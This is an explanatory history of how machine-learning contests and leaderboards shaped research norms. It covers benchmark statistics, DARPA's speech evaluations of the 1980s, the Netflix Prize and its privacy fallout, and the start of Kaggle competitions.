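# How contests and leaderboards shaped research norms in machine learning

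## How contests, benchmarks and leaderboards work, and which research norms are in question

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its researchers judge progress largely by competition. They run their programs on the same data, score the results by the same rule and publish the ranking. This practice goes back to speech recognition projects funded in the late 1980s by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The rankings now matter well outside universities. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that heads of technology companies cite their firms' test scores to shareholders.

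AI companies also hire from the older mathematics and programming contests that students enter at school and university. Entrants in those contests have limited time to solve problems whose answers the organisers already know. Machine learning researchers rank methods rather than people, by how well each method performs on unseen data.

### Student contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws more than 600 school students from over 110. According to the IMO, each contestant works on six problems over two days, for four and a half hours a day, and must write complete proofs. Markers give up to seven points a problem, including partial credit, and in some years nobody earns the full 42. About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the participating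 countries propose problems, which must not have appeared in earlier competitions, and a jury of team leaders picks the final six.

Its counterpart in programming, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), dates from 1989. The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) allow each country up to four contestants of secondary-school age. On each of two days, contestants have five hours for three tasks worth 100 points each. The organisers split every task into subtasks and run each submitted program on hidden test cases. Under the IOI's 2026 rules, a program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of that subtask's test cases, so a program that fails one test case can score zero on the whole subtask. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per task and keep their best result on each subtask. If a first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and a second program earns 0 and 40,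 the contestant ends with 70.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours and work on ten or more problems. Judges accept or reject each program outright. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lowest total time. For each solved problem, the ICPC counts the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted program, plus 20 for each earlier rejection. A team that solves a problem 90 minutes into the contest, after two rejections, adds 130 minutes to its total.

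In all three contests, someone other than the contestants chooses the problems. The ICPC's judges solve every problem before the finals, and countries must send the IMO a solution with each problem they propose. Contestants never have to wonder whether an answer exists or whether the problem is worth their time.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a scoring rule that many researchers use to compare methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, illustrate the idea with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each labelled with the correct answer. The task is to name the digit in an image. MNIST's makers split the images into 60,000 for training data and 10,000 for a held-out test set. A program learns from the training data to connect shapes with digits, and the trained program is called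 a model. Researchers keep the test set out of training and use it only to score the finished model. Without this split the score would mean little, because a program that had memorised the training images would get them all right but might fail on new ones.

A metric turns the model's answers into a number. For MNIST the metric is accuracy, the share of test images the model labels correctly, so 9,000 right out of 10,000 is 90%. A leaderboard is a public ranking of entries by that number, and the state of the art, or SOTA, is the best score reported so far on a benchmark. The state of the art on MNIST is about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers consider the benchmark too easy to be of further use.

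Written out, the error on the test set is an average:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ a test image, yᵢ its correct label and n the number of test images, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers want to know the expected error R(f), the average of ℓ over all the images of this kind that the model could be given. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify estimating R(f) from the average of ℓ over the test images. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The test images must be drawn independently from the same source that will supply the future images. There must also be enough of them.

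Hardt recounts that statisticians advised researchers to lock the test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to download. The common task framework is stricter. As Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) describe it in *Competition platforms*, competitors all work on the same task with public training data, and a neutral referee runs each entry on test data that they never see. Academic contests took time to adopt this arrangement. Escalante and Kruchinina, in *Academic Competitions*, name a 2003 contest on choosing which measurements in a dataset to use as one of the oldest in machine learning to withhold its test data.

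Even when the test examples are hidden, entrants who submit many times and watch their score can fit accidents of those examples, so that the gain vanishes on new ones. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting to the test set. To guard against it, the organisers of the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, and of the prediction competitions on the website Kaggle based the final ranking on a second hidden portion of the test data. The IOI's rules define the same thing as a form of cheating. Contestants may not work out the hidden test data and tailor a program to them, and the sign that they have done so is that the program would solve significantly fewer cases if the organisers swapped in an equivalent set.

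If all three conditions hold, the score supports a claim about images like those in MNIST. A broader claim, for example that the field is getting better at reading handwriting, needs further argument about construct validity, which is how far a score measures the ability it is said to measure.

### How much of a lead is luck

The 10,000 test images are a sample, and a different 10,000 would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the likely difference. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy, is

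SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 90% on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 89.4% to 90.6%. If a rival model scores 90.2%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is larger than that of either score, at √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 points. The rival's lead of 0.2 points is less than half of this and may well be luck.

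Analysts can make a more precise comparison because both models answered the same questions. If the models tend to get the same ones wrong, part of the noise cancels out, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. A correlation of 0.5 between their results reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.42 to 0.3 points, which is still too large for a lead of 0.2 points to be significant. The correlation would have to be above about 0.94 for that lead to be significant at the usual 5% level.

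Smaller tests are much noisier. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 3 points for a model that solves 85% of them. Larger tests can also be noisier than they look if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this using results from models made by the AI company Anthropic, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

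Halving the uncertainty in a score takes four times as many test questions. *Classifier uncertainty* (2020) estimates that bringing it below 0.1% would take a test set of several million items, far more than most researchers could collect. A smaller test set can still identify a likely winner. The same method, applied to a Kaggle contest with about 15,000 test images, gave the winning entry a 93% chance of being truly the best, though the order from fourth place down was much less certain.

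Ranking adds its own bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. When many models are about equally good, the top one probably had some luck with the questions, so its score overstates its ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks with scores for 173 models. They ranked the models on random samples of the tasks and measured how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling to account for the extra noise in smaller samples, they estimated that the scores of the two models tied for the lead, at 79.2%, were inflated by 0.9 points.

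To check the correction, they picked the winners on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation. The seven may still be real improvements, since the scores they replaced also included some luck. But in those cases, readers of the leaderboard had little reason to think the new leader was the better model. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in a leading tier and could not determine their order from the data.

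*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), a position paper, traces calls for proper statistical comparison back to 2006. It attributes their small effect to incentives, because authors who hedge lose out to authors who make bold claims, and hardly anyone enforces a standard. Miller describes the usual practice as printing the highest number in bold, often without testing whether the difference is meaningful.

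### Four norms, two charges and a defence

Four norms have developed around scores and contests. One is to compare methods by a single score on shared data. As Hardt summarizes it, researchers may do anything with the training set, and methods are ranked by their results on the test set.

Researchers also normally treat a new best score as progress and as grounds for publication. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Hardt's phrase, the "iron rule" of machine learning, for the norm that researchers justify a new algorithm mainly by beating the state of the art. The rule is stronger in some fields than in others. In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three researchers who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models. Those who studied how people use computers felt no such pressure, nor did those in systems and privacy research, where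 reviewers look for proofs and guarantees. So few people were interviewed that this is only an indication, but it fits a complaint that critics have made for years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticisms, quotes the researchers Koch and Peterson, who argue that if only a top score earns a prestigious publication, the safest course is to make small improvements to proven methods.

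Another norm is to prefer problems that can be scored. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens write that organisers and platforms must divide several jobs between them, including framing the problem to fit the common task framework. A question that cannot be framed that way does not become a contest. Koch and Peterson see the effect across the whole field, which they describe as a monoculture. They argue that several families of methods faded after about 2014, partly because the prevailing benchmarks suited deep learning (the training of large neural networks), whose scores rise reliably with scale. The position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas above marginal leaderboard gains, and objects equally to judging work by intricate theorems.

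The last norm is that laboratories judge people by their contest results. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised research posts for students and recent graduates who had proved themselves in "elite competitions and challenges" (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that many of its strongest researchers "first distinguished themselves through mathematics or programming competitions".

Critics say these norms lead researchers to neglect problem formulation, which means deciding what question to ask and what would count as an answer before trying to answer it. They say the norms also lead researchers to neglect safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm. The main defence is that a score on a test both sides have accepted settles disputes that argument could not.

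## DARPA's speech recognition evaluations

In the mid-1980s DARPA began to fund speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into text, on the condition that researchers let an outside body score their programs. By 1988 the scores had settled a dispute over methods that researchers had not settled by debate. Laboratories working on handwriting had tried something similar around 1960, though no funder required it.

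### Highleyman's handwriting data

Several American laboratories were then writing programs to read handwritten letters and numbers, and each tested its program on its own samples. At Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner that converted handwriting to punch cards. They had fifty people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which made 1,800 characters. They then tried a method that Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had published. According to Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, the inventors had reported that it recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognised 19.6% of those on the new cards.

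Bledsoe had expected better and asked for the data. He trained his method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, which is probably the first recorded use of a held-out test set in the field. After adjusting the method's settings, he still had an error of about 60%, which he blamed on the small dataset. A researcher named Chow then reduced the error to 41.7% on the same split, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The ten test writers had supplied 360 characters, so Chow's program misread 150 of them and Bledsoe's about 216. Each score has a standard error of roughly 2.6 percentage points, or somewhat more if the errors were concentrated among particular writers, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

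Highleyman made at least six more copies, and in 1963 he offered the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting" standard and thought a formal one should be more complete. The practice did not become common. Before the 1980s, pattern recognition researchers seldom relied on accuracy to argue for their methods, because they knew how much it depended on the data.

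### Pierce's attack and the lean years

Speech recognition had meanwhile lost most of its backers. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation in 1966 and a much harsher letter about speech recognition in 1969. Koch and Peterson (2024) quote the letter in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history drawn largely from interviews. Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer", and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

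In 1971 DARPA made one more attempt, starting a five-year program in speech understanding with numerical targets. According to *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), a system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and make fewer than 10% semantic errors. A system could therefore get some words wrong and still pass if it got the meaning right. After the mid-1970s, DARPA funded no similar speech program for about ten years.

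Elsewhere in AI, the agency seldom asked for anything so definite. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing work, believed in funding people rather than projects, and the agency gave large grants to a few groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Koch and Peterson cite a history commissioned by DARPA that describes how program managers judged results in the 1980s. Many managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, and grantees kept a code of silence about each other's failures. The managers relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", and watched how other grantees reacted to a talk.

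Kenneth Church, a computational linguist who was a student in those years, remembers the same problem from the researchers' side. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a pyramid scheme in which each proposal promised more than the last, and researchers declared the promised problems solved at the end of each grant. When Church was preparing a paper in the late 1980s on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues advised against it because the field had already declared that problem solved, along with the rest of syntax. Church and Hestness also say that reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the others. When the AI boom of the early 1980s collapsed, funders had no dependable way to tell which claims to believe.

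### How a round worked

DARPA's remedy was the common task framework, which it introduced between 1985 and 1987. It first chose a task narrow enough to measure. In the early speech projects, people read aloud sentences on a restricted subject, with vocabularies that started at about 1,000 words. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts to build and adjust its program. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, then supplied recordings that no team had heard and scored each program's transcripts. NIST was neutral in that it had no program of its own in the contest.

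The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I)/N

N is the number of words the speaker actually said. S counts the words the program replaced with wrong ones, D the words it left out and I the words it added. If someone says "list the ships in the gulf today" and the program writes "list ships in the golf of today", it has dropped "the", turned "gulf" into "golf" and inserted "of". That is three errors in seven words, a rate of 43%. The missing "the" counts as much as the wrong "gulf", although only the second would mislead anyone. Researchers at the time knew that counting words was crude, and Koch and Peterson list what it ignored, including meaning, idiom and a word's importance in the sentence. It also differed from DARPA's 1971 criterion, which counted errors of meaning.

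The teams were ranked by score. Under the original plan, the winner would get the grant, and every team had to disclose its methods so that the losers could learn why they had lost. In practice, DARPA kept several teams working in parallel. The disclosure rule had effects its designers may not have foreseen. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the method began as insurance against fraud and proved extraordinarily good at getting researchers to communicate. Researchers could also keep using shared data after the evaluation rounds ended. A first version of TIMIT, a speech dataset with a fixed division into training and test recordings, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, and researchers could test their systems on it whenever they liked.

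### The rounds of 1987 and 1988

The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, which relied on knowledge of speech and language that people had written into it. The research company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. Each state has a certain probability of leading to the next and a certain probability of producing a given stretch of audio, and the program estimates these probabilities from transcribed recordings. Given a new recording A, it looks for the sequence of words W that makes

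P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that those words would sound like the recording, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them.

BBN's model won narrowly, which surprised most people. In 1988 DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based system decisively. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries and so had an interest in the outcome.

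Koch and Peterson conclude that a crude measure settled a choice between two approaches that years of qualitative debate had not. They describe the margins but do not give the scores, so readers cannot check the narrow 1987 win against sampling error. That round also had only one entry on each side, so it compared two teams as much as two ideas. The 1988 round is better evidence because it had more entries and a wider margin. Even so, the contest showed only that statistical models transcribed words better with the computers and recordings then available. Reddy and James Baker had already built a hidden Markov model at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, under DARPA's earlier program, and Koch and Peterson attribute the long delay to slow machines and scarce digital data. The contest scores gave people who disliked the method a reason to take it seriously.

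### Who deserves the credit

Accounts differ over who originated the scheme and when. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager, who proposed it in 1985, when the agency had only a small budget for speech. They write that Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw its potential and organised the first competition in 1987. Orr and Kang credit Wayne and give the date as 1986. Church (2017) largely agrees in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, writing that Wayne restarted the funding of speech and language research in the mid-1980s with a new emphasis on evaluation.

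Most of the disagreement about dates disappears if the proposal, the program and the first contest are dated separately. Baumann's *Speech Recognition* (1986) collects the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held in February 1986, with a reporting period that began in September 1985. The program was therefore running before the first contest in 1987, the year from which the AAAS abstract dates the method. As for who was responsible, Koch and Peterson's account of Sears carries some weight because they interviewed program managers who had brought formal evaluation into the field. Church knew the research community well but was writing in Wayne's honour. All of these accounts would fit if Sears made the proposal and Wayne turned it into a working institution.

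Fred Jelinek led IBM's speech group, which Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, place among the early champions of systems that learn from data instead of following linguists' rules. Jelinek is famous for joking that IBM's recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. The joke presupposes that the group regularly measured its own system, but it did so internally rather than in a public contest with a neutral scorer.

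### What researchers lost and gained

At first, both government agencies and researchers had objections to the scheme. Sceptics in the agencies, with Pierce's letter in mind, said that "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure". Researchers resented the loss of freedom. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who had earlier worked at Bell Labs, recalls a colleague complaining that it was like being back in first grade. Orr and Kang quote a longer version, in which the pupil is told exactly what to do and then "tested over and over".

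The textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021) quotes Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Church called this hill climbing. A researcher makes one change to a program, scores it again on data set aside for the purpose, and keeps the change if the score rises. Most gains are small, but they accumulate, and researchers in other laboratories can build on the best program so far. The method depends on a score that is quick and cheap to compute, and expert evaluation is too slow and expensive. Its weakness is that researchers may keep making small improvements to one approach and never try a different one that could score higher. Scoring a program hourly on the same data also risks overfitting to that data. The official rounds used new recordings, so they helped check for overfitting as well as rank the programs.

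The scheme also restored trust. Church called it glamour-and-deceit-proof, an answer to Pierce's two accusations, and a manager could show sponsors a plot of falling error rates. Church maintains that no other kind of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America. The claim can't be tested, and Church's own field was among those that benefited, but it is plausible given the ten years without a DARPA speech program. Orr and Kang add that funders no longer had to rely on engineers' accounts of their progress, since a person who knew nothing about acoustics could read a score. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money, presumably because they valued the data and the comparison.

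### The spread to text

Computational linguists, who write programs to process language, took up the habit within a decade. Church and Hestness recall that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, and that most did ten years later. In 1992 DARPA and NIST launched the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual workshop with shared language tasks, best known for document search. Researchers in document search had shared test collections since the 1960s, so TREC expanded an existing practice.

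Searches need different scoring from transcripts, because many documents may be good answers to one query. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the program returned. If a program returns ten documents, six of them relevant, and the collection holds 20 relevant documents, its precision is 60% and its recall is 30%. A large collection would take too long to read in full, so TREC's organisers run the programs first, and judges read only documents that at least one program has returned. This works well for precision. Recall is harder to estimate, because the unjudged documents have to be counted somehow, and the common practice is to count them as irrelevant. A new program that finds a relevant document all its predecessors missed therefore gets no credit for it.

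The speech evaluations became less rigid. Weinstein (1994), summarising a DARPA-sponsored workshop, praised a new "hub and spoke" design for balancing common evaluation with diverse research goals. Teams took a central test, the hub, and chose among additional tests of particular difficulties, the spokes. The organisers evidently saw that a single test had narrowed research, and they gave teams back some choice.

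### Who chose the problems

Koch and Peterson see the speech program as the point when AI researchers gave up autonomy in return for measurable progress. They distinguish organic evaluation from formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, a scientist's peers weigh many qualities, such as novelty, simplicity and explanatory power, and take years to reach a view. Formal evaluation is centralised and quick, and it reduces those qualities to one or a few numbers. Under the common task framework, DARPA took over from researchers the job of choosing problems. It divided the problems into tasks it thought attainable and invited companies to compete with universities for its funding.

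Supporters see the same arrangement as a great strength. A summary by AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, of a history of the field that Liberman wrote with Wayne himself attributes the advances in speech and language technology to DARPA's "crisp, aggressive, and quantitative technical objectives", long-term funding and the common task method. On this view, researchers could concentrate on solutions because somebody competent had already chosen the problem.

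Most researchers had never had the autonomy that was lost. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, remembered meetings in the early 1970s at which 20 or 30 grant holders talked science for a few days and helped the agency plan its next year or two. Feigenbaum said that outsiders saw an "in" group of a few famous professors and their students, and an "out" group. Program managers later took the choice of problems mainly from the "in" group. A newcomer with a good recogniser and no connections was better off under the contests, and the AAAS abstract suggests that lower barriers to entry may have been among the method's most important effects.

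For the 1980s, Koch and Peterson rely on interviews and archives, and some of their sources, including Makhoul, were on the winning side. Their count of publications, which starts only in 1993, shows that the field stayed varied through two decades of scoring. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular for a time, and each had strengths besides accuracy. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to journal editors and theorists, who still cared about other qualities, such as how many examples a program needed to learn. They also argue that, with the small datasets and slow computers of the time, no family of methods could become much more accurate than the rest. The monoculture they describe set in only later, once deep learning had overcome that limit. By their own evidence, scoring alone did not make researchers converge on one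 method.

Church and Hestness, who broadly favour evaluation, give evidence that the choice of task led researchers astray. They name one problem after Jack Godfrey, who noticed that systems performed very differently in academic contests than on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry cared about. Funding agencies responded with tests on unfamiliar languages and on languages with little data. Part-of-speech tagging, which Church's colleagues had called solved, had a different problem. Human judges disagree with one another about as often as a program disagrees with them, and the scoring cannot distinguish a defensible difference of opinion from a mistake no person would make. Church and Hestness believe this has held back progress for decades. Better answer keys would help, but the commercial case for them is weak and nobody has found the money.

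Church had helped found a workshop in 1993 to make room for statistical work among the older approaches. Church later wrote that the effort had succeeded too well, and that "now there is no longer much room for anything else". By then, computer science conferences were running their own contests, some with cash prizes, without DARPA or NIST, the agencies that had started the earlier ones. Companies had also begun to replace the government as sponsors.

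## The Netflix Prize and Kaggle competitions

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Orr and Kang treat the contest as the point when machine learning moved from government-led evaluations to challenges run by industry, and they report more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries. Most presumably never submitted a serious entry, since Joseph Sill (2010) counts 5,169 competing teams in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Sill had left a hedge fund job before entering, and his team came second. Kaggle, founded three years after the prize began, made such contests routine.

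### What the entrants had to predict

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings, each from one to five stars, which 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films and television series. Each rating came with its date and with a number in place of the customer's name. Entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings, for which Netflix disclosed only the customer number, the title and the date. It scored them by root mean squared error:

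RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ the rating the customer gave, and n the number of ratings. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so four predictions that are each off by one star have an RMSE of 1, the same as three exact predictions and one that is off by two stars.

Scores fell within a narrow range. A program that predicted each film's average rating for every user had an RMSE of 1.0540, and Cinematch had 0.9514. The target was 0.8563, so Netflix was asking for an improvement on Cinematch roughly as large as Cinematch's improvement on simple averages.

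Netflix split the 2.8 million ratings at random into two halves, the quiz set and the test set, and did not tell entrants which ratings were in which. Teams could submit once a day. Netflix posted each team's RMSE on the quiz set on a public leaderboard but kept the RMSE on the test set, which decided the prize, private. It also offered an annual Progress Prize of $50,000 for the best entry, if it improved on the previous year's best by at least 1%. The winners had to publish their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them, much as DARPA had required of its speech teams. Several other leading teams published theirs voluntarily.

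### Why blends won

An entrant using the name Simon Funk made an early breakthrough, jumped to fourth place and then explained the method on a personal website. The method, matrix factorization, assigns a short list of numbers to every customer and every film. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. A customer with the numbers (1.5, 0.5) and a film with (2, 1) give 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 stars. The program adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers represent, but Sill found that one of them separated teen comedies from classics such as *Citizen Kane*.

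In the entry that won the first Progress Prize, combining the two strongest methods gave a lower error than either did alone. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's account from inside Netflix, reports an RMSE of 0.8914 for matrix factorization and 0.8990 for a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. A weighted combination of the two had an RMSE of 0.88.

The reason is that the two methods made partly different mistakes. If two sets of predictions have errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean squared error of their average is

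(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

If the two methods' errors were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), averaging the methods would give an RMSE of about 0.895, worse than matrix factorization alone. An RMSE of 0.88 from an even average implies a correlation of about 0.93. This small amount of disagreement therefore improved the result by more than a percentage point, in a contest where teams spent weeks pursuing gains of hundredths of a point.

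Entrants learned to look for models that differed from the ones they already had, even if the new models predicted poorly alone. Sill's favourite example predicted ratings from the day of the week alone, because people rate films a little lower on Mondays. It was useless by itself but improved a blend in which no other model took account of the day. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who used the contest as a class project at Caltech, graded each student team by how much its program improved the class's joint blend, which gave students a reason to try unpopular methods. The contest is a counterexample to the criticism that a single metric makes everyone work on the same method, at least while entrants were pooling their work.

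The same arithmetic made it worthwhile for rival teams to merge. The Grand Prize Team invited anyone who could improve its score to join. Its founders kept a third of any winnings and promised the rest to newcomers in proportion to their contribution, which made each basis point of improvement, or 0.0001 of RMSE, worth about $7,000. Sill joined with a method for varying the weights in the blend, for example by the number of ratings a film had, and improved the team's score by more than ten basis points.

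### A finish decided by twenty minutes

On June 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, reached 0.8558 on the quiz set. Under the rules, other teams then had one month to beat that score. The Grand Prize Team joined its remaining rivals to form The Ensemble, a group of 30 people that stayed secret until the day before the deadline and then took first place with 0.8554. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos matched that score with 20 minutes left, and The Ensemble improved to 0.8553 just before the contest closed.

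The Ensemble finished first on the Netflix Prize's public leaderboard, but it tied with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the test set, where both teams scored 0.8567. Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted earlier.

The two leaders' scores were 13 and 14 basis points worse on the test set than on the quiz set. Most of that gap arose because the test set contained slightly harder ratings. Cinematch, which nobody had tuned on the leaderboard, was also 11 basis points worse on the test set, at 0.9525 against 0.9514. Sill worried about overfitting after nearly three years of daily feedback, but the leaders' overfitting to the quiz set came to two or three basis points out of a total improvement of more than 950.

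### What Netflix did with the results

Netflix never used the final winning entry, for which it paid $1 million, but it did use algorithms from earlier in the contest. The team that won the first Progress Prize reported working more than 2,000 hours and blending 107 models. Netflix took the two best, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine, and rebuilt them to handle more than five billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million and to keep learning as customers added more. Both were in use in 2013, according to Amatriain (2013), and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

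Netflix used only two of the 107 models because they provided nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. All 107 together reached 0.8712, an improvement of 8.43% on Cinematch, while the two best reached 0.88, or about 7.5%. Adding the other 105 would have taken far more engineering work. The contest rules counted accuracy and ignored that work, so entrants had no reason to stop at two models. Amatriain writes that Netflix tested some of the new methods in the final winning entry and found that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of putting them into service.

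Sill gives a more favourable account, in which Netflix adopted many of the winning techniques and customer loyalty increased as a result. Amatriain had direct knowledge of the system and is probably more reliable about what was running. The two accounts can overlap, though, because the final entry also contained the two methods that Netflix had adopted earlier.

The business had also changed. Netflix launched streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. When it posted DVDs, a star rating was the main evidence that a customer had watched a film at all. With streaming, Netflix could see what people played, when they stopped and which suggestions they ignored. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt conclude that there were much better ways to help people find something to watch than to concentrate on titles with a high predicted rating. Netflix now had to rank titles by how likely a customer was to play and enjoy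 them. Amatriain gives a simple version of such a ranking:

score(u, v) = w₁p(v) + w₂r(u, v) + b

Here p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating that customer u would probably give it, and the program learns the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b from past behaviour. The predicted rating, which thousands of people had spent three years working on, was now one term in a sum. Netflix then judged changes to the system by running experiments on live customers and measuring whether they kept their subscriptions.

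Amatriain acknowledges that rating error was always a "proxy question", which Netflix chose because it was easier to measure than the quality of recommendations. It was a reasonable proxy for a DVD company in 2006, but the contest rules kept it fixed, so entrants were still judged on it as it became outdated.

The average also did not show where the models failed. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blogger's analysis of the winning predictions, found that the comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* had an RMSE of 1.1934, the highest of any film with more than 50,000 ratings. An entrant had found its error to be just as high earlier in the contest. Some of this error may be impossible to remove because people do not rate consistently. Amatriain notes that the limit this inconsistency sets on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold.

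### The people in the data

Netflix told entrants that it had removed all identifying information and altered some of the ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this gave people little protection. Their program starts with a few facts about a person, such as some films they have seen and roughly when they rated them. It scores every record in the dataset by how well the record fits those facts, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It declares a match only if the best record scores at least 1.5 standard deviations higher than the second best.

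Narayanan and Shmatikov found that eight dated ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates of the others were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. They also compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found two apparent matches, whose best-matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate. From one person's full record, they inferred political views and guessed at religious ones. They called this a proof of concept because the sample was too small to show how many users someone could identify this way. They also checked the records of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other.

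The privacy breach could also have distorted the contest's scores, because anyone who identified enough subscribers and obtained their real ratings would know some of the hidden answers. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that knowing the true ratings of about 1% of subscribers would improve an entry's RMSE by 1%, roughly the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2007.

Netflix went ahead with plans for a second contest in 2009. According to Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, the new data would have included customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, and the leading team would have won $500,000 after six months and another $500,000 after 18 months. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, raised concerns. AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) describes a lawsuit that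 accused Netflix of breaking a federal law against disclosing what people rent. Netflix cancelled the second contest in March 2010. Mithal (2010), the FTC official who closed the inquiry, wrote that Netflix had committed to giving any future dataset only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use.

In KDnuggets' *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010), the site's editor called the cancellation a "big loss for research" and suggested asking subscribers to opt in. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), the two researchers also called it a sad day. They pointed out that they had published a first draft two weeks after the original data came out, and had assumed that any second release would take account of it. The episode is some of the clearest evidence from the contest for the charge that score-keeping leads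 people to neglect harm, though the fault lay with Netflix, since entrants had no say in what it released.

### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle began by running contests as a service for companies and researchers with a prediction problem. Orr and Kang count more than 600 competitions on the site by December 2023. One of them, on distinguishing students' essays from those written by language models, had drawn 2,516 teams and over 38,900 entries, or about 15 per team.

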